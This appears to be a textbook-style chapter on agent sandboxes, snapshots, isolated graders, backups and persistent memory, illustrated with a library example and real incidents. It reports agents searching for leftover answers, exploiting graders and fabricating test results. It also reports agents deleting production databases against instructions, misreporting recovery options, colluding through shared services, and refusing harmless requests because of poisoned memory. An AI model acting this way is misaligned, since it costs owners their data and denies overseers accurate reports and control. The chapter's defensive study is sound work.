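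Finally, the agent's work usually leaves the sandbox. Once the developer accepts the corrected fine calculation, it runs on the library's own server, with access to real loans and without the sandbox's limits. LangChain advises treating everything produced inside a sandbox as untrusted, so the developer still has to review and test the change before it goes live.

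## Environments made to be deleted

A sandbox's limits apply while the agent works, but what remains afterwards depends on how long the environment lasts and what the agent or harness copies out of it. When a service deletes a disposable environment, it removes the agent's failed experiments and also any results that nobody copied out.

### From image to deletion

A disposable environment starts from a recipe. For the library repair, it might look like this:

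```
image:      Linux with Python and pytest
project:    copy of the library's repository
limits:     4 processors, 4 GB of memory
network:    pypi.org only
idle stop:  after 300 seconds
export:     changed code, to a new branch
```

The service creates a container from the image, adds the project and applies the limits. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that takes such requests. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses it to train and test agents. While a sandbox runs, edited files, installed packages and running services carry over from one command to the next. The caller stops the sandbox, or the platform removes it when its time limit expires, so abandoned sandboxes do not hold memory forever.

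Creating many environments at once can take longer than the agents' work. Huang's team started 8,192 containers on ten machines. The whole job took more than 60 minutes when each machine had to download complete images first, but about 35 minutes when the machines fetched only the parts of an image that programs opened. This was as fast as having every image already on the machine.

Deleting an environment also deletes its results unless someone has arranged to copy them out. The recipe above exports only changed code, so deletion would destroy `affected.csv`, the agent's list of incorrect fines. In the documentation for its agent toolkit, OpenAI recommends that developers name the output folders in the recipe and review files before moving them out, especially if the agent could read private documents.

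### What survives a pause, a snapshot or deletion

An agent's state is spread over several layers, and each operation preserves different ones. The table applies when the harness keeps the conversation log outside the environment.

| Layer | Library example | Pause | Snapshot | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Corrected function | Kept | Saved | Lost unless exported |
| Running processes | A test server | Frozen, then continue | Saved only in a full snapshot | End |
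| Memory | Loan records loaded by a script | Kept | Saved only in a full snapshot | Lost |
| Credentials | Key for the loan service | Copy kept, but the key may expire | Copy may be saved too | Copy lost, but the key still works |
| Conversation log | Tool calls and their results | Unaffected | Not included | Unaffected |
| Outside records | Loan database, sent emails | Unaffected | Not included | Unaffected |

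DSec pauses a container by freezing its processes and moving their memory to disk, and a microVM by saving its memory and shutting it down. Either one resumes automatically at the next request. DeepSeek pauses sandboxes when a training job loses its processors to another job, because the agents' half-finished work would otherwise occupy memory while idle.

Snapshots vary in what they save. Those in OpenAI's toolkit save the files in the workspace but not storage connected from elsewhere. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, saves both the files and the memory, including running programs.

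A snapshot can also copy a secret into every environment that starts from it. OpenAI therefore lets developers mark sensitive values as temporary, so that each new session has to receive them again. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a stricter rule for copying an agent from a saved state, under which the copy loses any pending actions and any expired or revoked permissions.

### Why Anthropic took the harness out of the container

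Anthropic first built its hosted agent service with the harness, the conversation log and the sandbox in a single container. This was simple, but a container failure destroyed the whole session. An unresponsive session was also hard to diagnose, because a harness fault, lost network data and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To find the cause, an engineer would have had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data. Anthropic compares such a container to a "pet", system administrators' slang for a server they must not lose, as opposed to "cattle", which are interchangeable.

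In the design Anthropic published in April 2026, both the container and the harness can be replaced if they fail. The harness runs outside the container and writes each event to a separate log. If the harness crashes, the service starts another, which reads the log and continues from the last event.

The log does not restore the files, however. Suppose the library agent's container fails after the agent has corrected the function but before it has sent the change to the repository. The new container holds the old function, while the log records an edit and a passing test. The agent has to repeat the edit, which it can copy from the log, and rerun the test. A large file generated by a program would take longer to replace, because the log contains only the command that produced it.

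The change also let the model start responding sooner. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start and copy the repository, even if the agent never ran a command. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the log. The median time to the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds. A session that opens by running the tests still has to wait for a container before it gets a result.

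DeepSeek separated the same parts for a different reason. Its agent loop used to run inside the training job, so an interruption to the job destroyed the loop but left the sandbox intact. To recover, the system reused the recorded results from a log of commands, because running some commands twice would have changed the outcome. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the loop has run on the sandbox platform, and the training job reconnects to it after an interruption. DeepSeek thus keeps the loop running, whereas Anthropic's harness can crash without losing its progress because the log preserves it.

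### One environment per call or per task

Suppose the library's environment takes 90 seconds to prepare, mostly to install packages and load test data, and the agent makes 40 tool calls. With a new environment for each call, setup takes

40 × 90 = 3,600 seconds,

or one hour. If a single environment lasts for the whole task, setup takes 90 seconds. Separate environments would also discard the agent's edit before the next call could test it, unless the harness carried the files across.

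As a compromise, the service can prepare the environment once, restore the latest snapshot before each call and save a new one afterwards. In tests reported in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), E2B took an average of 0.42 seconds to restore a snapshot and 1.07 seconds to save one. At those speeds, snapshots would add about 60 seconds over 40 calls, for a total of two and a half minutes, but the harness could go back to the state before any call.

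A separate environment for each call suits short, independent jobs better. DSec runs such jobs in containers that it has already started and cleans up after each one. Huang's team describes this cleanup as "best-effort", so it gives a weaker guarantee than deletion.

Keeping one environment for the whole task creates a security risk. If the agent installs a malicious package on the third of 40 calls, that package can affect the remaining 37.

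### Snapshots, forks and rollback

A rollback returns an environment to a saved state. If a new package breaks the library's tests, the agent can roll back to the state saved before it installed the package. A fork starts several environments from the same saved state. If two repairs look plausible, the harness can fork the environment, try one repair in each copy and keep the repair that works.

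Both operations have to handle files and memory together. Dong and colleagues explain that if only the files are rolled back, a running program may still hold data from files that no longer exist. If only the program is rolled back, it will work on files that no longer match what it has in memory.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed. In the software repair runs its developers studied, an average step changed 12.2% of a program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current layer of changes read-only and adds an empty layer on top for later edits. To restore them, it switches back to an earlier stack of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the program and starts a new one from it. The two share all the memory that neither has changed.

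The average times on software repair tasks were:

| System | Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy | Copy the files back and rerun earlier commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Snapshot of the virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Snapshot of the virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Changed files and memory only | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox also saves while the model is writing its next response, so the agent does not have to wait. These differences matter for tree search, in which an agent tries many continuations of a task and keeps returning to earlier points. In 30-step searches, DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time needed for model calls and commands, while E2B added 64% to 86% and CubeSandbox added 74% to 104%. The difference would matter little for an agent that rolls back once or twice in a task, as the library's might.

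DeltaBox gains some of its speed by isolating the branches of a search less from one another. All the branches run inside one virtual machine and share its kernel. They also share files outside the managed project folder, and a rollback does not restore those files. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each branch its own machine.

Many agent systems save fewer layers than this. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) tested five systems in 1,735 runs, restoring each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint. LangGraph and CrewAI save the record of the agent's progress but not its files. Hermes and Cline save the project files and can restore them separately from the conversation. E2B saves the whole sandbox.

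In 84% of runs with the first four systems, the checkpoint lacked something that the agent needed later, and it came back in a different version. This never happened with E2B. With Hermes and Cline, 70% of runs ended up with parts from different moments. In the library project, such a rollback could restore the faulty function while the conversation still contained the report that the tests had passed. These rates are for rollbacks to an arbitrary point. Users who choose the point themselves, or who tell Cline to restore the files and the conversation together, should see fewer mismatches.

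Even a complete snapshot does not make a run repeatable. In half of the E2B runs, the agent took a materially different path when it continued from the same state, because a model's output varies. The meaning of saved notes can also change. The most common vague reference Wu's team found in saved states was "now", which refers to a different time after a rollback unless the notes include a date.

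### Idle sandboxes and distorted measurements

An environment that lasts for a whole task is idle whenever the model is writing. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that, in one set of runs, a machine that reserved each sandbox's full allowance used only 23% of its processor capacity over six hours. This waste matters more as models become cheaper. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, processors and memory accounted for 16% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna.

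Operators therefore put more sandboxes on a machine than it could serve if all were busy. DSec fits up to 3,200 containers on one machine. However, several agents may start heavy work at the same moment and slow each other down. Most tasks just take longer as a result. But an agent trying to speed up a program may conclude that its latest change made the program slower, when another sandbox was using the processor.

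TideSand, which Li's team built to prevent this, controls when commands start. When the machine is busy, it holds back any model response that contains a demanding tool call. The agent cannot tell this delay from a slow model, and the command then runs at full speed. When memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and loads it back before their next command. If a sudden peak still overloads the machine, TideSand stops a few commands, rolls back their sandboxes and reruns the commands later.

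In replays of agent runs recorded on three benchmarks, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation. At a similar speed, 7% to 44% more commands finished close to their normal time with TideSand than with simple overbooking. TideSand rolled back fewer than 0.5% of commands.

The researchers also rescored identical programs from 32 optimization tasks. Overbooking changed the scores by +77% on average, and TideSand by −4%. Gains and losses partly cancel out in these averages, so the spread is more revealing. The standard deviation was 278 percentage points with overbooking, 14 with TideSand, and 5 when the researchers repeated the test with full reservation. Because the recordings were fixed, the experiment could not show how agents would have reacted to the distorted timings. Those reactions might have made the errors larger.

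### Clean resets for training and testing

In a benchmark, each attempt at a task must start from the same state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a trial and recommends several trials per task. Their average score means little if one trial can inherit files from another.

An incomplete reset does more damage in training. If one attempt leaves the corrected library function behind, the next attempt can pass the test without doing anything, and training will reward the agent for it.

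There are too many sandboxes to check by hand. One DSec unit of about 160 machines runs about three million sandboxes a day, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training that generation of models raised demand to millions of sandboxes at once.

Deleting an environment does not remove an answer stored in the image it was created from. DeepSeek has agents build many of its training environments by working in a sandbox, whose disk is then saved as an image. The solution used to check the task could remain on that disk, so DeepSeek gives the building agents separate accounts and removes leftover data before saving the image. Huang and colleagues found that agents in training searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers, and DeepSeek has since restricted access to those files and logs.

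Tests leave traces too, such as temporary files and cached results. DeltaBox can take a snapshot before a test and roll back once it has the result, so the test does not affect the agent's later work.

### A grader the agent cannot alter

A grader decides whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic advises grading the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment, rather than what the agent wrote. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should check the database for the reservation. But the agent has had control of that environment, possibly including the files and programs the grader relies on.

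This weakness is common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three strong models were instructed to try to pass tasks without doing the work. They found a confirmed way to do so in 47 of the 89 environments in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The audit did not measure how often agents cheat without being asked to.

Some precautions need no new design. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, the harness copies in the grading criteria only after the agent has stopped. It shuts down any processes the agent left running and takes the grade from the grader's output, not from a file the agent could have edited.

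A separate, clean container for the tests closes more gaps, but the tests still have to run the agent's code there. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, therefore divide grading between two places. Their framework, SplitBench, would test the library function like this:

1. The harness copies the agent's finished code into a fresh environment.
2. A trusted program outside that environment sends in two dates, 28 February and 1 March 2024.
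3. The function runs on those dates, and the environment sends back its answer.
4. The trusted program compares the answer with the correct one, two days, and decides the result.

The correct answer never enters the environment where the agent's code runs, so even code that took over the whole environment could only send back a guess. Each test, or group of related tests, gets its own fresh environment. Without this separation, the first part of the tests in one Terminal-Bench task could leave behind a file that made the second part pass.

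Houlamy's team used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench's results matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of ordinary attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks. SplitBench accepted none, partly because each converted task had to reject the attacks written for it.

In a harder trial, agents that could read the grading code but not the answers tried new attacks. SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none succeeded through a flaw in the framework. A separate grader cannot fix a weak test, such as the library test that uses only one pair of dates.

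*BenchShield* (2026) gives two more examples from Terminal-Bench 3, both with an isolated grader. In one, the submitted code switched off a check that the grader depended on. In the other, the agent downloaded the hidden answers and built its submission from them. The grader worked as designed both times, so only a record of how the agent reached its result could expose the problem.

### What deletion cannot undo

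Deletion and rollback affect only what is inside the environment. Suppose the library agent emails a reader about the wrong fine, exposes the key for the loan service and changes a loan record:

| Action | What deletion removes | What remains | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent | The agent's draft | The message in the reader's inbox | Send a correction |
| Key leaked | The agent's copy | Every other copy | Cancel the key and issue a new one |
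| Loan record changed | The script that changed it | The new value | Write back the old value, if someone kept it |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions a system can reverse from those it can only compensate for, such as by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice, and those that are final, such as a completed payment between banks. It proposes that the rollback screen show which effects will remain, so that users do not assume "undo" reverses everything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers specify the compensating action before they allow the original one.

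Compensation can also come too late. If the reader has already paid the wrong fine, correcting the fine does not return the money. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this "phantom compensation", because the system has cancelled its own action but a consequence remains.

Rollback creates a new risk that the agent will lose track of what it has done. If the harness restores a snapshot from before the agent sent an email, the agent may send it again. Changing when the action is recorded does not solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically by repeating it, and in 93 when the record came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The researchers caused every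 interruption on purpose, so these figures do not show how often such failures occur in normal use. In the benchmark runs, where few tasks touched outside services, only 2.3% had a lasting effect that the restored agent no longer knew about.

An agent can safely resend a payment request only if the outside service helps, such as by giving effect to each uniquely numbered request only once. Without such a number or a way to check what happened, the agent can't tell whether a request that timed out succeeded. On the agent's side, *Agent libOS* keeps the record of outside effects when it restores everything else. Few systems do this much, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback.

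Deleting sandboxes also does not separate agents that share a resource that outlasts them. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a persistent shared service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and Houlamy and colleagues. Any store that several sandboxes can write to therefore needs its own access rules and resets.

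## Machines and data that last

A disposable container starts every task from the same clean state. When an agent works on the developer's laptop, on the server behind the library's website or in a workspace it has used for months, each task starts with whatever earlier tasks left behind.

Suppose the agent misreads a date format on Monday and writes wrong return dates into the live loan database. The library's software charges fines based on those dates, and by Friday some readers have paid them. If staff record 200 loans a day, restoring Monday's backup on Friday would remove the wrong dates but also about 800 correct loans. Permissions last as well. A database password that the developer saved in a file on the laptop for one afternoon stays there until someone deletes it, and any agent that can read the file can use the password.

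### 290 reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents misuse their access to files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

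The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

In the 207 incidents and demonstrations, the most common harm was overwriting or altering files (44%), followed by deleting them (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of these reports. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's home folder, because the shell uses `~` as shorthand for that folder.

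In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It recognized the damage and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Most users noticed the damage at once, but in about one case in six they found out later or not at all.

In 40% of the reports with known outcomes, the damage was unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. In another 29%, repairs took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. In the remaining 31%, the damage was easy to reverse, often through version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files.

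Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from public reports, because the number of sessions that ended without harm is unknown. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, but Claude Code may have more users, or users who report problems more often. People who lose a week's work are more likely to write about it than people who undo a mistake in a minute, so the 40% may overstate how often damage is permanent. Damage that nobody noticed is missing from the count. The figures for types of harm also include the 49 demonstrated attacks, which may not have harmed any real user.

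The study is more useful for its causes, which the researchers identified across all 290 reports:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user wanted archived |
| Model did not follow an instruction | 56 | Compaction had removed the instruction |
| Model followed a prompt injection | 21 | A web page led it to leak a secret |
| Harness's protections failed | 147 | A rule for the file-reading tool did not cover the shell |
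| Harness's rules did not suit the task | 130 | A user switched off delete protection, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| User had approved everything in advance | 80 | The user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts |
| Approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | It showed a routine command but not what the script would do |

Many reports have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. Better models would therefore remove only part of the problem. In 28 reports, the model could not have followed the user's instruction because that instruction was no longer in the prompt.

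### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues argue that users and agents lack information about what a command does to files and a way to prevent or reverse its effects. They built YoloFS, a file system (the software that carries out requests to read and write files), to supply both. It is named after "YOLO mode", users' term for letting an agent run without approval prompts.

Suppose the library agent runs `clean_up.py` on the developer's laptop. The script should remove temporary files, but it also rewrites a settings file and deletes `loans_2023.csv`. YoloFS handles these changes by staging them, which means holding them back until the user accepts them:

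1. YoloFS sits between the command and the laptop's ordinary file system, so every file operation passes through it.
2. When the script deletes `loans_2023.csv`, YoloFS marks the file as absent in the agent's view. The real file stays on the disk.
3. When the script rewrites the settings, YoloFS copies the original into a separate store and applies the changes to the copy.
4. YoloFS records each change in a journal, which the agent cannot get around by using a different command.
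5. When the agent has finished, the developer sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes to the disk or discards them. The agent can do neither.

YoloFS builds the agent's view from a map that links each path to either a staged copy, a file on the disk, or nothing. Renaming a file changes only the map. Older systems that stage changes in layers often have to copy the whole file to rename it, which is slow for a large database.

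Staging alone would leave the agent with one pile of changes from all its commands. YoloFS therefore also takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal, and shows the agent what changed since the previous marker:

```
Command:        python clean_up.py
Deleted:        tmp/cache.txt
                loans_2023.csv
Modified:       settings.json
Snapshot:       7
```

If the agent sees that deleting the loan file was wrong, it can return to snapshot 6 and try another way. When a command changes a file that an earlier snapshot contains, YoloFS writes to a new copy and keeps the old one. Returning to a snapshot does not erase what came after it, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return, and the developer can see what the agent abandoned. DeltaBox's snapshots restore running programs as well as files, but they do not show the agent what each command changed.

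Reading a secret is different, because no snapshot can make the agent or an outside server forget it. YoloFS controls such access with rules that the user can extend while the agent works:

```
~/library/               allow
~/                       ask
~/loan-archive/          read-only
~/.ssh/                  deny
```

The closest matching rule applies, so the agent can change files in the project even though the home folder containing it is marked "ask". A fifth setting lets programs read freely but requires approval before they write. If a script tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the file, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or save the answer as a rule. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the request.

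This differs from an ordinary approval prompt because the question is about a file, not a command. "May this program read your login key?" is easier to judge than a 330-character command, the longest Codex produced in the study's tests. Unlike a command filter, the rule also covers every command that tries to reach the file.

### Hidden damage and routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents use this information by preparing 11 small projects in which a routine command caused hidden damage. For example, a script meant to format code also deleted documentation. In some projects the agent could read the script beforehand, while in others its behavior was hidden across several files or inside a compiled program. The agents were not prompted to look for damage.

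| Setup | Agent undid the damage | Damage staged for the user | Agent asked the user | Damage happened | Command did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because Claude Code used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. Codex asked because its sandbox had blocked the command, but its question did not mention the hidden damage, so a user could easily have agreed.

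In the other three tasks with YoloFS, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude considered normal for publishing a program. The researchers count these cases as prevented because the changes had not reached the disk, but the user still has to read the final list and object. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, so some would probably accept these changes too. However, one review at the end takes less attention than dozens of prompts.

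The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. This gave the agents without YoloFS a better chance of reading the scripts first, but it also kept the lists of changes short. A wrongly deleted file would be harder to spot in a build that creates thousands of files.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file, sometimes outside the project. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced how often it interrupted the user from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task. Codex did equally well, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions per task. The test program granted every request, so the experiment measured how often agents interrupt users but not whether users would make good decisions.

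YoloFS hardly slows the computer down. Reading and writing a large staged file took about as long as on an ordinary file system. In a realistic session working on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

YoloFS can undo only changes to files it controls, and only before the user commits them. If `clean_up.py` sends a delete request to a loan database on another machine, the laptop's files don't change, so YoloFS has nothing to restore. It also cannot recall an email or cancel a leaked key. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services need the same three features: a list of effects, a way to reverse them, and a check before irreversible steps. The best-known losses of production data (the live data customers use) have involved such systems.

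### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database. It held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

No control separated the agent's work from the published app's data. The version of the app that the agent was working on used the same database, which Lemkin had not realized. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction in the prompt.

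Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data himself. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. So it had no good basis for saying what Replit could restore, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The company then introduced separate databases for development and production. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and the published app to the production one. By default, an agent told to delete "the database" therefore deletes only test data.

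Rollback may not restore everything users expect. Replit says that restoring an earlier version of a project leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Restoring the production database takes a separate procedure.

### A course platform, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses on working with data. He managed its servers on Amazon's cloud service AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it is responsible for. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how an agent in Claude Code deleted the whole platform while he was setting up a different website:

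1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one.
2. With no record of the existing servers, Terraform began to create new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped it.
3. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one. Terraform's list now contained the live platform.
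5. The agent proposed to delete the duplicates through Terraform because this would be simpler. Grigorev let it proceed, and Terraform deleted everything on the list.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the sequence, but it did so much damage because both websites shared one setup. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep them apart, and he had declined to save $5 to $10 a month.

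Grigorev also had a chance to stop the deletion, but the command did not name a database and the agent's reason for it sounded sensible. Zhong and colleagues describe this kind of uninformative approval. A list of the resources about to be deleted would have given him a much better chance of noticing the mistake.

The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. It contained two and a half years of coursework, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

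Grigorev called the incident his own fault. He moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection, and created backups that Terraform does not manage. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. It can write a plan, but he reviews and runs it himself.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk.

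To do this, the agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to the company's account at Railway, the hosting provider. The agent's request deleted the production database in nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

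Railway disputes parts of Crane's account, which he wrote before the company recovered the whole database. He said Railway's tokens could not be limited. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could create a token for a single project, but admits that the website did not make the choice clear. Crane also believed that all recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Railway says it keeps separate backups elsewhere in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

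A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but neither side disputes that a request sent by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to deletions on the website. A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for requests from programs.

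When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against unrequested destructive commands. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards from the same transcript that everyone else can read. But the transcript does show that the agent sent the deletion request despite a written rule against it.

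### Backups, delays and staged changes

| Incident | Missing permission or separation | Why the backups were in doubt | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate development database, enforced freeze | Agent wrongly said rollback was impossible | Lemkin recovered it |
| DataTalks.Club | Separate setup for each website, protection against deletion | Deletion removed the visible snapshots | AWS restored a hidden snapshot |
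| PocketOS | Token limited to its purpose, delay before deletion | Deletion made them look unavailable | Railway recovered it |

In each case the agent had valid access, so a sandbox that only stopped it from breaking out would not have helped. All three owners eventually got their data back, but two of them needed copies they could not access themselves. Customers cannot rely on their provider having such a copy, and even a full recovery came too late for the people waiting for their rental cars.

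A backup protects against an agent only if the agent lacks permission to delete it. Someone also has to test it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified". Grigorev's system now creates a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and keeps it until the next day. This tests the backup and leaves a recent copy ready to use.

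A backup lacks any data recorded after it was made. If the library makes a copy at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the copy lacks 21 hours of loans. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which stores changes continuously and can rebuild the database as it was at a chosen moment, in a new database next to the old one. After Monday's error with the return dates, the developer could compare the two databases on Friday and correct only the wrong dates, without losing the 800 loans recorded since.

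A deletion delay covers fewer mistakes, since it doesn't correct wrong values in a database that still exists. But it gives people time to react, which matters because agents work so fast. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's files at more than 460 a second, too fast for anyone to read the list and intervene.

Staged changes go further by showing the owner the effects before they happen. Railway's website collects changes to a project in a list that the user can edit before applying it. The PocketOS agent bypassed this list because it sent its request directly to the older API. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in harnesses whose rules for file tools do not cover the shell. A protection has to apply to every route to the data, including rarely used ones.

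It is not always clear whether an agent caused a loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described a case from Sweden in October 2026. According to the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of a competition show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead. In both versions, the backup system had failed and the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage.

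### OpenClaw and memory that lasts

The notes an agent keeps for itself can also cause problems. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer and answers through messaging apps such as Telegram. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes it as having full access to the machine and connections to services such as email and financial platforms. It is designed to learn from its owner over months. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, and researchers had listed more than 100 security flaws in it.

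OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a daily log for running notes and a `MEMORY.md` file for lasting facts, preferences and decisions. Before compaction, the harness prompts the model to save anything important to these files.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) expresses the first prompt of a session as C₀ = W ∥ u, where W is the saved workspace memory and u is the user's request, appended after it. If the agent writes a false statement into W, it will be part of C₀ in every later session until someone removes it. Unlike an error in an ordinary conversation, which disappears when the conversation ends, the saved statement can affect tasks unrelated to the one that produced it.

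In a demonstration in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a false rule in the agent's memory made it keep refusing harmless requests in later sessions. This shows that one memory entry can have a lasting effect, but not how often this happens to real users. An owner who saw only the refusals would have little reason to suspect a note from an earlier session.

Memory can also change for the worse without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) traces ordinary conversations with OpenClaw in which no single message was harmful. The agent gradually stored habits in `MEMORY.md`, including acting before asking when the user wrote phrases such as "just do it". A developer working for the library might write "just do it" about restarting a test server. If the agent saves that as a general preference, it may act without asking next month, when the task is to change loan records.

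Each rewrite of the notes can make the problem worse. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that maintaining a memory can change a statement's recorded source and what the agent may use it for. Suppose a reader's email claims that the library waives fines during school holidays. The agent might first write "a reader says fines are waived in school holidays", then shorten it a week later to "fines are waived in school holidays". The claim now reads as library policy, and nothing in the file shows that it came from a reader.

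Long sessions introduce their own errors. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that later steps may amplify a small early deviation, such as one that occurs after compaction drops an instruction. OpenClaw also responds to scheduled events, so it can act on these errors when nobody is present. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), OpenClaw mixes this background work with ordinary conversation as part of a design that many personal agents now share.

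In the experiments for *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw's memory provided "fairly unreliable" continuity between sessions. An owner may have to repeat a preference the agent should have kept, while an unnoticed mistake stays in its memory file.

### What is worth keeping

Letting an agent's machine and data persist has advantages. An agent with good notes does not have to relearn how the loan database works each morning, and its owner does not have to repeat every rule. A persistent machine keeps installed packages and half-finished work. Some tasks, such as answering readers' emails or correcting fines, make sense only on live data.

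These advantages do not require everything to last, or the agent to have the same control over all of it. The library could divide its data like this:

| What lasts | What the agent may do | How to reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|
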